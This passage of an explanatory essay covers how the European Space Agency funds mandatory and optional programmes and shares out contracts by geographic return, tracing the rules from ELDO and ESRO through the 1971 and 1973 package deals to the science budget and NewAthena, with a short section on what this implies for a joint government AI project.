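# The European Space Agency's optional programmes and geographic return, and what they offer a joint AI project

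## What ESA is and how its members share its costs and contracts

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation, based in Paris, through which 23 European states develop satellites, rockets and scientific spacecraft together. Ten of them founded it in 1975 by merging two older bodies, one for launchers and one for research satellites. The member states govern ESA through a Council, and a Director General, currently Josef Aschbacher, runs it from day to day. According to ESA, ministers meet as the Council every two or three years to set the agency's budget and decide which programmes begin or end.

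ESA's *Member States & Cooperating States* calls the agency "an entirely independent organisation" with close ties to the European Union (EU). The two memberships only partly overlap. Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom belong to ESA but not to the EU. Seven EU states are not full members of ESA. Four (Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia) are associate members, and three (Bulgaria, Croatia and Malta) have a looser status under which they agree on a five-year plan of activities with ESA. Cyprus is the newest associate. Its seven-year agreement took effect on 17 March 2026 and, according to ESA's *Cyprus becomes Associate Member of the European Space Agency* (2026), lets it take part in ESA's optional programmes.

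Canada is not a member of ESA, but it sits on the Council and joins some programmes under a cooperation agreement. The Space Review's *A big win for European space* reports that Canada committed €407.7 million at the November 2025 ministerial meeting, up from €98 million three years earlier.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

*DG Annual Press Conference 2026* (Aschbacher, 2026) gives ESA's budget for the year as €8.26 billion. The percentages below are also Aschbacher's, and the amounts are calculated from them.

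| Source of ESA's 2026 income | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Member states, for ESA's own programmes and activities | 64.2% | €5.30 billion |
| European Union | 23.4% | €1.93 billion |
| Other third parties | 7.9% | €0.65 billion |
| Eumetsat, the European weather-satellite organisation | 1.4% | €0.12 billion |
| Other | 3.1% | €0.26 billion |

The EU is in effect a customer. De Selding explains in *ESA 2026 budget up 7.6% with early effect of ministerial conference* that the EU hires ESA to do much of the technical work on the Copernicus Earth-observation satellites, the Galileo navigation system and IRIS², a planned network for secure communications. Much of the 7.9% from other third parties comes from single governments that have asked ESA to manage a national satellite project, such as Italy's Iride. ESA's rule for sharing out contracts governs the €5.30 billion that members pay as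 members, but it does not automatically govern the EU's €1.93 billion, because outside customers' agreements with ESA contain their own terms about which companies may do the work.

Members pledge most of their contributions several years ahead. At the November 2025 meeting in Bremen, they committed €22.3 billion, mostly for spending from 2026 to 2028. ESA (2025) called these the largest contributions in its history, 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation. According to Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget*, Germany promised €5.1 billion (23% of the total) and France and Italy 16% each, which together is more than half.

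ESA spends most of its budget on contracts. For 2025 it planned to spend about 60% on more than 1,500 contracts with commercial providers, according to Payload's *ESA's Budget Shrinks as Germany, Italy, and UK Cut Funding*. That is around €4.6 billion of a €7.68 billion budget. Of the 1,756 contracts that ESA signed directly with contractors in 2021, 742 were worth less than €200,000 and only 45 were worth more than €10 million. On a large project, one company, the prime contractor, holds the main contract and divides the work among subcontractors, often in several countries.

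### The two rules

Every ESA member must fund the agency's mandatory activities, with a contribution based on its national income. These activities are the space science programme and what ESA calls its basic activities, which ESA's *Funding* lists as studies of future projects, technology research, shared technical investments, information systems and training. Everything else is optional, including Earth observation, telecommunications, navigation, rockets and the International Space Station. Only the states that choose to take part in an optional programme pay for it, and each decides how much to contribute, within terms that the participants agree on.

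The other rule, geographic return, is that a country's industry should receive contracts roughly in proportion to the country's payments. If a state pays 10% of the cost of a new satellite, its companies should win about 10% of the work by value. ESA tracks this with a ratio called the return coefficient, which is ideally 1. It calculates the coefficient for each programme and for a country's dealings with the agency as a whole.

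The geographic return rule affects companies well before anyone signs a contract. A firm that wants to lead a project has to consider its partners' nationalities, because its team should roughly match the shares that governments are paying. Some invitations to bid are open only to companies from named countries. ESA also audits contractors to establish which country a piece of work belongs to. The auditors look beyond a company's registered office to where it makes decisions, does its research and will carry out the contract.

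ESA's rule of thumb is that about 20% of its members' money goes to mandatory activities and 80% to optional programmes. The 2026 budget fits this well. The science programme gets €692 million and basic activities €361 million, together almost exactly a fifth of what members pay in. Another €381 million is listed as "associated with General Budget", and if all of that counts as mandatory, the mandatory share rises to about 27%.

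The mandatory programme was at first the largest part of ESA's activities, but by 2016 it had shrunk to around 15% of the budget, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Provenance of the ESA budget for 2016* (2017). That figure is a share of the whole budget, including EU money, while today's 20% is a share of members' contributions. Members supplied 71% of the budget in 2016, so the mandatory programme came to about 21% of what they paid. The split between mandatory and optional programmes seems to have barely changed in a decade.

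An organisation has variable geometry when different groups of its members take part in different activities. At ESA, the same 23 members pay for the science programme every year, while each optional programme has its own list of participating states, each of which chooses how much to contribute.

One or two states sometimes provide most or all of the money for an optional programme or part of one. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the final record of the Bremen pledges, shows Belgium and Switzerland supplying nearly three quarters of the €1.76 billion for PRODEX, a programme for developing scientific experiments. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom pay nothing into it. Spain is the only state paying for a €325 million part of a new Earth-observation programme.

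### The problem the rules answer

Governments join ESA because some space projects are too big for any one of them. Once they pool their money, though, two worries follow.

The obvious worry for a member country is that its money will go to another country's industry. If ESA simply bought from the best bidder, firms with long experience and large factories would tend to win, and a smaller country's taxpayers could end up financing competitors of their own companies. A finance minister would have trouble defending that for long. Geographic return addresses this worry because a country that pays more can expect more work. The ESA Convention, the agency's founding treaty, states the aim more loosely. Article VII, reproduced in ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, calls for all members to participate "in an equitable manner, having regard to their financial contribution".

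The second worry is that members want different things from the project. At the ministerial meeting in Bremen, Poland put €55 million into the first phase of a programme to develop imaging satellites for security and civil uses, more than France, Germany and Italy together. The United Kingdom put in nothing. Marta Wachowicz, the head of Poland's space agency, had said a week earlier that the meeting should be "more security driven". Because the programme was optional, Poland could go ahead without first persuading the United Kingdom. At the same meeting, human and robotic exploration received about 20% less than ESA had requested, while a competition for new rockets drew more than twice its target. With a single common budget, ministers would have had to bargain over all of this as one package, and would probably have agreed either on one that some states resented paying for or on one reduced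 to what no state minded.

Both rules involve trade-offs. The same Article VII also requires ESA to be cost-effective and to make European industry more competitive worldwide. It requires competitive bidding too, but the other aims of ESA's industrial policy take priority where they conflict with it. Not all members are happy with this. In Bremen, Philippe Baptiste, the French minister responsible for space, told the other ministers that Europe had to give up its "pipe dreams", and named geographic return as the first one to drop.

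### Three kinds of benefit

A country's spending on ESA can bring it contracts and jobs, use of the product, and knowledge. Arguments about whether it gets its money's worth often go wrong because they don't separate these benefits.

**Contracts and jobs** are the easiest to count. ESA (2025) projects that the €16.9 billion members subscribed in 2022 will generate €22 billion of GDP and €6 billion of tax revenue, and support more than 260,000 job-years (one job-year is one person employed for one year). Aschbacher's slides add the two money figures to get €28 billion, which probably counts some euros twice, since governments collect much of their tax out of that GDP. Almost any €16.9 billion of public spending would also create jobs, so a total like this cannot show that space was the best place to spend it. Evidence about what happens to the companies is more useful. The UK Space Agency's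 *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report*, which assesses the agency's own policy, found increases in growth, employment, productivity and private investment that outlasted the contracts at British firms that had worked for ESA over the previous decade.

**Use of the product** means what people do with a satellite once it is in orbit. ESA names transport, energy, food supply and public safety among the sectors that space systems support. Aschbacher's figures for jobs and GDP exclude this benefit, as the slide notes. Use need not depend on who won the contracts. A farmer can get the same position fix from an open navigation signal whether their country built half the satellite or none of it. Other products are much easier to restrict. Whoever controls a surveillance satellite, for example, can decide who sees the pictures.

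**Knowledge** is the hardest of the three to restrict to members. According to ESA (2025), the science programme's 53 missions have led to more than 94,000 scientific publications and over a million gigabytes of data, which ESA has shared with scientists around the world. Under the Convention, as printed in Slovenia's ratification law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije (MKEVA)*, ESA must also disclose the inventions and technical data it owns to its member states, which may use them for their own purposes free of charge. If the results reach everybody anyway, each government has a reason to let the others pay, which is one argument for making contributions to the science programme mandatory.

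Some knowledge, however, stays with the company and country that developed it. Engineers who have built a rocket engine know things that no published paper contains. Advanced design work is therefore worth more to a country than routine assembly at the same price, and ESA partly allows for this by weighting contracts according to their technological interest when it calculates each country's return.

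Geographic return divides up contracts and whatever skill comes with them. The return coefficient does not measure how much a country uses the satellites or how much its scientists learn from the data. A state with a perfect coefficient of 1 may get little out of a finished system that a state with a poor coefficient depends on every day.

### The same problem in a joint AI project

Governments planning a joint AI project, in which several states pay for and govern the development of advanced AI together, would face both worries too. Each would ask whose companies were getting the money, and they would not all want the same systems. But the mix of benefits would differ from ESA's. A large part of the budget would go on compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models, and a data centre is harder to divide into national work packages than a rocket. The main product would be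 a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Members might therefore care less about construction contracts than about time on the machines, access to the finished model, or a copy of the weights, and ESA's coefficient does not measure any of these.

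## ELDO, ESRO and the founding bargain, 1962–1975

ESA's rules on optional programmes and geographic return both come from the two bodies that merged to form it, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) and the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO). European governments founded them by treaty in 1962. *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958–1987* (Krige and Russo, 2000), the official history, uses the archives of both organisations to trace their development.

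### ELDO and the Europa rocket

ELDO began as a British attempt to find a new use for a cancelled missile. In April 1960 the British government cancelled Blue Streak as a nuclear weapon, largely because an enemy could destroy it in its silo. Britain had already spent about £60 million on it, and Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, wanted to turn it into the first stage of a satellite launcher. Macmillan was also preparing to apply to join the European Economic Community and hoped that a joint rocket would help the application. To attract partners, his government offered to let them build the rest of the rocket.

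| Country | Part of the Europa programme | Original share of cost | Share from 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | First stage (Blue Streak) | 38.79% | 27% |
| France | Second stage (Coralie) | 23.93% | 25% |
| Germany | Third stage (Astris) | 22.01% | 27% |
| Italy | Test satellites | 9.78% | 12% |
| Belgium | Ground guidance station | 2.85% | 9% together with the Netherlands |
| Netherlands | Telemetry (radio data from the rocket) | 2.64% | 9% together with Belgium |
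| Australia | Launch site at Woomera | In kind | In kind |

In September 1961 Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist and a pioneer of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, told British and French officials in Rome that a project split in this way would be very hard to coordinate. He later wrote that any reasonable person could foresee disputes if the stages did not fit together. He also disliked that governments had assigned the work in advance for political reasons, whereas CERN gave its contracts to the best bidder.

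Under the ELDO treaty, each government managed its own part of the rocket and placed the contracts with its own companies. ELDO's secretariat could only try to coordinate them and had no firm control over the engineering or the spending.

Costs rose quickly. In 1961 the governments expected to pay £70 million, or 196 million accounting units (MAU), with each unit worth one US dollar. By the end of 1965 the estimate was 335 MAU. In July 1966 ministers set a ceiling of 626 MAU for an expanded programme. It added motors and a new guidance system so that a second version of the rocket, Europa II, could take a small satellite to geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator. Less than two years later a working group expected the expanded programme to cost between 710 and 770 MAU.

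Britain tried to leave ELDO in 1966. Its own stage, Blue Streak, was nearly finished, so most of what Britain still owed would go towards the French and German stages. The Dutch minister complained that Britain had already received its full benefit from the programme while the Netherlands had received very little. The partners kept Britain in by cutting its share to 27%, and agreed that each country should get work worth at least 80% of what it paid. But from 1968 Britain refused to pay for any further overruns, and in 1969 it settled for a last contribution of £11 million.

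Blue Streak flew well, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Both launches in 1967 failed because of the French second stage. The German third stage failed in November 1968, probably because of a helium leak, and again in July 1969 because of an electrical fault. In June 1970 the nose cone failed to separate and a faulty valve weakened the third stage, which fell into the Caribbean. Europa II flew once, on 5 November 1971. Its guidance computer failed and the rocket broke up after about two and a half minutes.

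### Was the division of work to blame?

General Robert Aubinière, then head of the French space agency CNES, led the inquiry into the last failure and reported in 1972. His commission put most of the blame on the secretariat's lack of technical authority, which it traced to the founders' insistence that national agencies place the contracts. Nobody had overall charge of making the parts work together. The commission's worst example was in the third stage, where two companies had built adjoining sections of the electrical system without following elementary rules for separating signals from power. Dividing the work between countries could not have caused that fault, since both companies were German, but a stronger central team might well have caught it.

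Historians of management largely agree with Aubinière. Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, says that ELDO adopted American management methods only haphazardly. Lichtgarn's review quotes the book as saying that ELDO's staff "struggled against a fatally flawed management structure". It also mentions half a dozen failures at the interfaces between parts, which Lichtgarn attributes to poor communication between countries and their contractors. NASA (2013), also reviewing Johnson, contrasts ELDO with ESRO, which borrowed NASA's methods and produced a series of working satellites. ESRO also spread its work over several countries, which suggests that doing so was not enough on its own to make Europa fail. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ESRO's satellites were much simpler than a three-stage rocket, and NASA launched them.

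The division of work did make the design very hard to change. In 1965 most members of a working group concluded that the best way to save money was to drop the French second stage, which would save about 50 MAU and still leave a useful rocket. The French members refused, since French companies would have lost their part in the project. In 1968 ELDO made cuts that fell largely on Italy's test satellite. Italy demanded compensation, refused to vote for the 1969 budget, and eventually got about 10 MAU off its bill. A stronger secretariat could have prevented bad wiring, but to make changes like these it would still have had to ask a government to give up its part of the rocket.

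### ESRO's return rule

ESRO's founders modelled their treaty on CERN's, and the first draft contained no rule about where contracts should go, although ESA states that it and its predecessors applied geographic return "from the outset". Austria, which in the end did not join, proposed such a rule. In June 1962 the founding conference resolved that ESRO should spread its orders among members "as equitably as possible", with geography the last of four considerations, after scientific, technological and economic ones.

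Members then argued for several years about what this meant. The Dutch had received plenty of building work, because ESRO's main technical centre was in the Netherlands, and they objected to giving building work and stationery the same weight as spacecraft work. The British wanted to weight them more or less equally, because they cared about how much money came back. In 1965 the members agreed to count contracts of technical interest at 100% of their value, and land, buildings, administration and transport equipment at 25%. Britain had wanted at least 50% for this second group.

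Krige and Russo's figures up to October 1966 show how far the members were from balance. The last column is the return coefficient, each member's share of weighted contracts divided by its share of contributions.

| Country | Share of contributions | Share of weighted contracts | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19.10% | 38.90% | 2.03 |
| Switzerland | 3.43% | 6.50% | 1.90 |
| Belgium | 4.42% | 6.99% | 1.58 |
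| Netherlands | 4.24% | 6.40% | 1.51 |
| Italy | 11.70% | 8.90% | 0.76 |
| Sweden | 5.17% | 3.30% | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 25.00% | 15.09% | 0.60 |
| Germany | 22.60% | 12.30% | 0.54 |
| Spain | 2.66% | 1.00% | 0.38 |
| Denmark | 2.21% | 0.68% | 0.31 |

Some delegates proposed treating companies from countries that already had more than their share of work as outsiders, who could win only if their bid was much better or 10–20% cheaper. France, which had the most to lose, suggested instead that these companies team up with ones from countries that had too little. By the end of 1966 the members had agreed that ESRO could turn down the best offer for the sake of geographic return, preferably in favour of an international team, but only if the winning bid cost at most 10% more than the lowest acceptable one. Companies were already adapting by forming three standing consortia, each with members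 in at least five countries, and prime contractors began to choose some partners by nationality.

Hermann Bondi, who became ESRO's Director General in November 1967, promised every member a coefficient of at least 0.7 by 1971 and worried less about countries that had more than their share. Five members were below 0.7 in the 1966 figures. Italy's overall coefficient was above 0.7, yet Italy complained most strongly. It threatened to leave ESRO in 1968 and blocked that year's budget, mainly because its companies had so little of the work on two satellites, TD-1 and TD-2.

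ESRO resolved that quarrel using a treaty article that became important later. The article, on "special projects", allowed some members to pay for a project without the rest. Bondi used it to save one of the two TD satellites, and Italy did not take part.

### Why applications could not be compulsory

By the late 1960s most governments were more interested in satellites for communications, weather and air traffic than in pure science. Adding these applications to the common budget was the obvious course, but a difficult one, because ESRO's members had to agree unanimously on its spending ceiling for each three-year period. Any one of them could therefore stop a compulsory programme, and they disagreed about nearly everything it would include.

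Britain warmly supported science but wanted proof at each stage that an applications satellite would cover its costs, and it would not fund a new European rocket. France and Germany wanted to commit at once to developing applications satellites through to completion. At a ministerial meeting in July 1970, they asked for 91 MAU over three years for three kinds of satellite. Britain, Italy and Spain wanted to pay for studies first, and the communications and air-traffic satellites got only 5 MAU each for the next year. France also made its support conditional on every member paying for science, applications and launchers together, which Britain would not do.

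In November 1970 Belgium, France and Germany announced that they would go ahead without the others if they had to. A month later France threatened to leave ESRO, and the three countries proposed cutting the science budget for 1972–74 to 70 MAU, although ministers had earlier discussed 112 MAU for a three-year period. Britain and Sweden replied that they might leave too. The members asked Giampiero Puppi, the incoming chairman of ESRO's Council, to find a compromise by mid-1971.

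### The first package deal, 1971

Puppi at first suggested making everything optional from 1975, including science, except for some basic technology work and shared costs. Most members objected because they thought a compulsory science programme would hold the organisation together, and science stayed compulsory. In return, France secured a low science budget. Puppi had considered 35 MAU a year the minimum for a worthwhile programme, and scientists had asked for 43 to 47, but the members settled on 27, plus 1 for contingencies.

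Applications programmes became optional, but Britain, France, Germany and Italy promised to treat them as compulsory for themselves and together guaranteed 70 MAU a year from 1974 to 1980. Smaller countries could then join without fearing that a big member would drop out and leave them with the costs. Those that joined paid in proportion to their national income.

The Council adopted the package in December 1971. Nine of the ten members agreed to help fund air-traffic and weather satellites, and all of them except Spain joined the communications programme. Denmark, which was leaving ESRO at the time, made no commitments, though it came back afterwards. The members later abandoned the air-traffic satellite.

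No part of the deal would have passed separately. France wanted money moved from science to applications and could block the science budget until that happened, so the scientists' supporters needed its vote. The smaller countries needed the big four's guarantee. The deal did not address whether to build a European rocket or who would build it.

### Symphonie and the American terms

In 1967 France and Germany agreed to build a communications satellite, Symphonie, and planned to launch it on Europa II. After Europa II failed in 1971, they had to consider an American rocket.

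NASA told France and Germany in September 1972 that it would launch Symphonie without conditions if the satellite was purely experimental. To keep the option of commercial use, they would have to satisfy the American interpretation of the rules of Intelsat, the international organisation for satellite communications. In practice, the United States would launch a regional commercial system only if either it or two thirds of Intelsat's members supported the system. French and German negotiators went to Washington early in 1973, but the Americans would not change their position.

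This gave French supporters of a European launcher their best argument, since it suggested that American interests could decide whether Europe had its own commercial satellites. But it probably didn't create the French policy, because CNES engineers had already designed a rocket called LIIIS, later renamed Ariane, and published their proposal in the same month as NASA's answer. Germany faced the same terms over the same satellite, but its government thought the United States would refuse too few launches to justify the cost of a new rocket.

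### The second package deal, 1973

Germany was more interested in working with NASA. The United States had invited Europe to help build the Space Shuttle and related systems, but by June 1972 it had withdrawn most of the interesting parts of the offer. That left Spacelab, a laboratory in the Shuttle's cargo bay where scientists could work in orbit. German industry hoped to learn from it how to manage a large space system. NASA wanted a firm commitment by mid-August 1973.

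France, meanwhile, persuaded its partners to drop ELDO's next rocket, Europa III, in favour of LIIIS. It offered to pay most of the cost and carry the development risk, provided that CNES managed the project and a French company or French-led consortium was prime contractor. This answered Aubinière's criticism of ELDO, because one agency would be in charge of the rocket even though other countries would still build parts of it. In return for its partners' money, France would take a small part in Spacelab.

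In the summer of 1973 Britain added a third project, a satellite for ships called Marots. Michael Heseltine, the minister responsible for space, wanted partners for it, and said Britain would contribute to the launcher only if France helped pay for Marots. British companies were also to supply the launcher's guidance system.

Ministers met on 12 July and could not fill the funding gaps, mostly because Italy's new government was not ready to commit itself. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister in the chair, spent two weeks travelling between capitals with little success. When the ministers met again on 31 July, Hanin took each delegation aside and asked for the most it could pay. They signed at five in the morning on 1 August, listing the missing money under the heading "Italy and others".

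| Country | Launcher (LIIIS, later Ariane) | Spacelab | Marots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | **62.50%** | 10.00% | 15.00% |
| Germany | DM 320 million (about 18.5%) | **52.55%** | 20.00% |
| United Kingdom | 11.25 MAU (about 2.5%) | 6.30% | **56.00%** |
| Belgium | 5.00% | 4.20% | 1.00% |
| Netherlands | 1.00% | 2.00% | – |
| Spain | 2.00% | 2.80% | – |
| Switzerland | 1.15% | 1.05% | – |
| Denmark | 0.50% | – | – |
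| Italy and others | 6.00% | 21.10% | 8.00% |

Each of the three large countries was paying for more than half of its own favourite project and needed the others to pay the rest. Hanin recalled that every country refused to join the others' projects unless they accepted its own. At the planned costs of 445 MAU for the launcher, 308 for Spacelab and about 60 for Marots, Germany was putting roughly 94 MAU into the French and British projects, more than twice the 40 or so that France was putting into the German and British ones. Germany evidently thought the bargain worth having anyway, and because of NASA's deadline it could not wait for better terms.

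The 1973 deal also dropped the link between contributions and national income, which the first package had kept for applications programmes. Heseltine had called that link the main obstacle to putting all of Europe's space spending into one agency. A country could now pay 62.5% of the cost of one programme and 10% of another, depending on how much it wanted each.

### What the Convention kept

Ten governments signed the ESA Convention at the end of May 1975, largely formalising what the two deals had settled. Most of ESA's arrangements came from ESRO, including the compulsory science budget, contributions based on national income, and geographic return with weighted contracts. Like ESRO, ESA also places its own contracts instead of leaving this to governments. ESA inherited from ELDO the task of developing launchers and the practice of negotiating each country's share.

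ESRO and ELDO had both let members stay out of a project. ESRO did so through its special projects, and ELDO's treaty allowed a member to declare itself "not interested" in a further programme, as Britain did in December 1968. The Convention made these exceptions the normal arrangement.

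## The science programme every member must fund

Every ESA member must help fund the science programme for as long as it belongs to the agency. The programme builds and runs space telescopes, probes to planets and comets, and satellites that study the Sun. Its 2026 budget is €692 million, about 13% of what members pay the agency.

### How members share the cost

Article XIII of ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005) bases each member's share of the cost of mandatory activities on its average national income over the three latest years with available statistics. The Council updates these shares every three years by a two-thirds vote of all members. It can temporarily reduce a country's share in special circumstances, such as low income per head. No country has to pay more than 25% of the total.

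Germany, the largest economy among the members, has roughly a fifth of their combined income according to recent GDP figures, though the official scale may differ by a point or two. At that share, it would contribute about €138 million to the 2026 science budget and another €72 million to the €361 million for basic activities. The 25% cap would be €173 million for science, so it does not currently affect Germany or any smaller economy.

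### Who decides

The Council decides how much money the science programme gets, and all members must agree. Article XI of the Convention requires it to set the level for five years at a time. But it sets a new level every three years, which replaces the old one for the last two years of its term. In Bremen in November 2025, ministers set the level for 2026 to 2030, although their 2022 decision already covered 2026 and 2027. If one country had refused, the old level would presumably have applied for those two years, leaving some time to settle the dispute.

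Within that total, the Science Programme Committee chooses the missions. Each member has one vote, so Luxembourg has as much say as Germany. Scientists propose missions in open competitions, and ESA studies the cost and feasibility of the best ones. An advisory committee of scientists then makes recommendations, and ESA takes a proposal to the Science Programme Committee.

Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy pay more than half of the science budget but have only four of the 23 votes. Smaller countries can outvote them on a mission, but raising the science budget requires unanimity, so any country can block an increase. A country that owes more than a full year's contributions normally loses its vote, and the others can then reach unanimity without it.

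### Planning over decades

The guaranteed budget lets ESA plan science missions in cycles of 10 to 20 years. The current cycle is Cosmic Vision and the next is Voyage 2050. Because the programme is compulsory, governments don't have to promise money for a single project over such a long period, which few would do.

Rosetta, a mission to a comet, needed that patience. The European Space Sciences Committee's *Uplifting ESA Science Funding* (2023), a briefing from a group that advises on European space research, traces the mission back to 1985, when ESA planned to bring a sample home with NASA's help. NASA withdrew after the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and ESA approved a redesigned mission in 1993. Then an Ariane 5 rocket failed shortly before Rosetta was due to launch, so Rosetta missed its launch window and had to go to a different comet. It left Earth in March 2004, and its lander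 touched down in November 2014, 29 years after the work began.

The Science Programme Committee still makes commitments on this timescale. In June 2026, according to ESA, it extended all 13 missions whose current science phase was about to end. It also adopted Arrakihs, a small telescope for studying the faint outskirts of galaxies, which commits ESA to building and launching it by the end of 2030. ESA recommended Plasma Observatory, a group of seven satellites that will study how energy from the Sun moves through the Earth's magnetic field. ESA's *Seven-spacecraft observatory to study plasma universe* reports that the members selected it in November. Its launch is planned for 2038, eight years after the last year for which ministers have set the budget. The members are relying on future governments to keep renewing the programme, as governments have done since ESA began.

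### How unanimity holds the total down

The least willing government can cap science spending. Britain nearly did this at a ministerial meeting in Toulouse in October 1995. The members unanimously froze the science budget at 347 million accounting units a year from 1996 to 2000, with compensation only for inflation above 3%. A British minister, quoted in Hansard (1995), said this was about 15% below earlier proposals. With inflation at 3%, the budget would lose about 11% of its purchasing power between 1996 and 2000.

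Times Higher Education's *Ministers agree to slash space budget* (1995) largely credits British insistence for the deal. The British research council for astronomy was spending £40 million a year on ESA, a fifth of its budget, and expected to save £15 million over five years. It argued that a cheaper ESA would leave countries more money to build scientific instruments for ESA's missions.

ESA responded to the freeze by cutting costs and introducing smaller, cheaper types of mission, the first of which was Mars Express. In 1999 ministers added a little money so that Mars Express could go ahead without delaying two telescopes, but according to ESA (1999) the increase covered barely a third of the mission's cost. Economising had some good results, since Mars Express is still working and is one of the 13 missions extended in 2026.

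Scientists then hoped for growth of about 5% a year above inflation, but ministers refused it in 2001. The revised programme, described in Physics World's *Europe unveils new plan for space science* (2002), aimed to save about €500 million over ten years and left out a mission to Venus, which ESA later reinstated and launched in 2005. In December 2005 ministers granted 2.5% a year. Southwood (2005), then ESA's science director, told scientists in *Report from Ministerial Council Meeting* that this was the first increase above inflation in 15 years. SpaceNews (2005) linked governments' caution to the five-year commitment, which made them examine the science programme more closely than any other at ESA.

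The same thing happened in the following decade. The European Space Sciences Committee (2016) backed a request for an increase of 2% above inflation, but the members decided not to compensate for inflation at all from 2017 to 2021, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. In 2019 ministers raised the budget to €2.83 billion, which the European Science Foundation called a substantial increase. Before the 2022 meeting ESA was seeking 25–30% more money overall, but de Selding, in *ESA's seeking a big budget boost from November ministers' meeting*, reported that the science programme had been told to expect no real increase. High inflation then reduced what the budget could buy.

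The approximate figures below come from a chart published by ESA and are all in 2025 prices.

| Year | Science budget |
|---|---|
| 2016 | €640 million |
| 2022 | €680 million |
| 2024 | €640 million |
| 2028 (planned) | €730 million |

The planned rise comes from the Bremen resolution, in which members agreed to €3.787 billion over five years, with increases of 3.5% a year above inflation until 2028, according to ESA's *Funding boost unlocks future space science programme* (2025). Agence Europe's *ESA's Director General defends three-year budget* shows that this was the full amount the Director General had proposed. The budget can therefore grow under the unanimity rule. But the 2028 budget would be only about 14% higher than in 2016, an average rise of 1.1% a year.

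The voting rule is probably not the only reason for this slow growth. Several governments may have been happy with a cheap science programme and let the most reluctant one argue against increases. Optional programmes can also get less money than ESA requests. In 2022 ministers fully funded the modest request for science but gave less than ESA wanted for Earth observation and exploration, and the European Space Sciences Committee complained that those programmes had lost scientific work as a result.

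Unlike an optional programme, the science programme cannot grow just because its keenest members want to pay more. If Germany wanted to pay another €10 million, the fixed scale of contributions would require the other members to pay about €40 million more between them.

### Who pays for the instruments

The mandatory budget normally pays for the spacecraft, launch and operations, while member states provide most of the scientific instruments at their own expense. MeteoWeb's *Spazio, l'Italia guiderà la nuova missione dell'ESA* (2026) reports that ESA has set aside about €727 million for the Plasma Observatory satellites, and that national space agencies will add money for the instruments and research.

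A country that pays to build an instrument gives its own researchers a head start, because Article III of the Convention lets the scientists responsible for an experiment use its results before ESA makes them widely available. The country's engineers also gain experience that is hard to get any other way.

Larger countries such as France and Germany generally fund instruments through their own space agencies. Others use the optional programme PRODEX. A country pays into it, and ESA uses the money for contracts with that country's own institutes and companies. Arrakihs has one instrument, a set of four cameras. Spain leads the group building it, and the other main partners are Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. PRODEX supports many of their contributions (ESA, 2026).

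The compulsory programme therefore depends on voluntary money. Members must help pay for a satellite but don't have to build instruments such as its camera, and a late instrument can delay the whole mission. In 2019 the European Space Sciences Committee, in *ESSC ESF Position on the Space 19 Programmes of ESA*, welcomed a proposal for ESA to support national instrument teams, partly to avoid such delays.

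### NewAthena

Both the fixed budget and the voluntary contributions caused trouble for Athena, a large X-ray telescope for studying black holes and the hot gas in galaxy clusters. ESA selected it in 2014. Athena and the other flagship mission, LISA, which will detect gravitational waves, were each supposed to cost ESA €1.05 billion, or about €1.17 billion in 2022 prices. By May 2022 the estimates were €1.9 billion for Athena and €1.5 billion for LISA. Together, that was more than the €2.83 billion ministers had granted in 2019 for five years of the entire science programme.

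Much of Athena's recent cost increase came from member states failing to deliver planned contributions. Paul McNamara, ESA's astronomy coordinator, told a NASA advisory committee that several had found they could not provide what they had planned and had asked ESA to take over (SpaceNews, 2022).

ESA had to cut something from the science programme, whereas in an optional programme it could have asked the most interested countries for larger subscriptions. McNamara (2022), in *Athena*, explained that ESA could keep both missions as designed only by starting nothing new for ten years and reconsidering the extensions of existing missions. ESA proposed suspending work on Athena instead, and astronomers campaigned to save it. In June 2022 the Science Programme Committee let the telescope project continue but refused to adopt it at €1.9 billion, according to the Athena Community Office's *Athena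 status*. The committee capped the combined cost of the two missions at €2.6 billion, and ESA set a target of €1.3 billion for a redesigned telescope, NewAthena.

Didier Barret compares the two designs in *Athena* (2024). He leads the team building the X-IFU, the instrument that measures the energy of incoming X-rays.

| | Athena (2022) | NewAthena (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mirror area, at an X-ray energy of 1 keV | 1.4 m² | 1.1 m² |
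| Angular resolution (smaller is sharper) | 5 arcseconds | 9 arcseconds |
| X-IFU energy resolution (smaller is better) | 2.5 eV | 4 eV |
| X-IFU pixels | 2,448 | 1,536 |
| X-IFU field of view | 5 arcminutes | 4 arcminutes |
| Planned lifetime | 4 years | 5 years |

The extra year nearly makes up for the smaller mirror, except when observing objects that change or fade quickly. A mirror of 1.1 m² collects about as much light in five years as one of 1.4 m² does in four. The loss of sharpness is harder to make up for. Each point of light will spread over about three times the area, so faint sources will be harder to tell apart and the telescope will be less able to survey the most distant galaxies.

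In *The X-ray Integral Field Unit at the end of the Athena reformulation*, Peille, Barret and colleagues (2025) report that most of the original scientific goals survive without major compromise, though some observations will take longer. They are building the X-IFU and so have an interest in its future, but the scientists ESA appointed to redefine the mission also concluded that NewAthena was still a flagship. The Science Programme Committee endorsed the new design in November 2023.

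ESA achieved some of its savings by shifting costs to others. The new design has a simpler cooling system, but ESA also made the national teams responsible for the X-IFU's cryostat, the insulated vessel that keeps the detectors cold. NASA agreed to supply the main cooler. Japan left the X-IFU project, and the United States, Spain and France took larger shares. NewAthena therefore fits the compulsory budget partly because it relies more on voluntary contributions, even though losing such contributions had helped make Athena unaffordable.

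The redesign also delayed the mission. ESA had planned to adopt Athena in June 2023 and launch it in the mid-2030s. It now expects to adopt NewAthena in 2027, and *The NewAthena X-ray Observatory* (Aird) gives a launch date of about 2039, 25 years after ESA selected the mission.

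## Joining and leaving optional programmes: the 2025 subscriptions

Most of the rules for starting, running and leaving an optional programme are in Annex III of the Convention, in ESA's published text.

### How a programme starts

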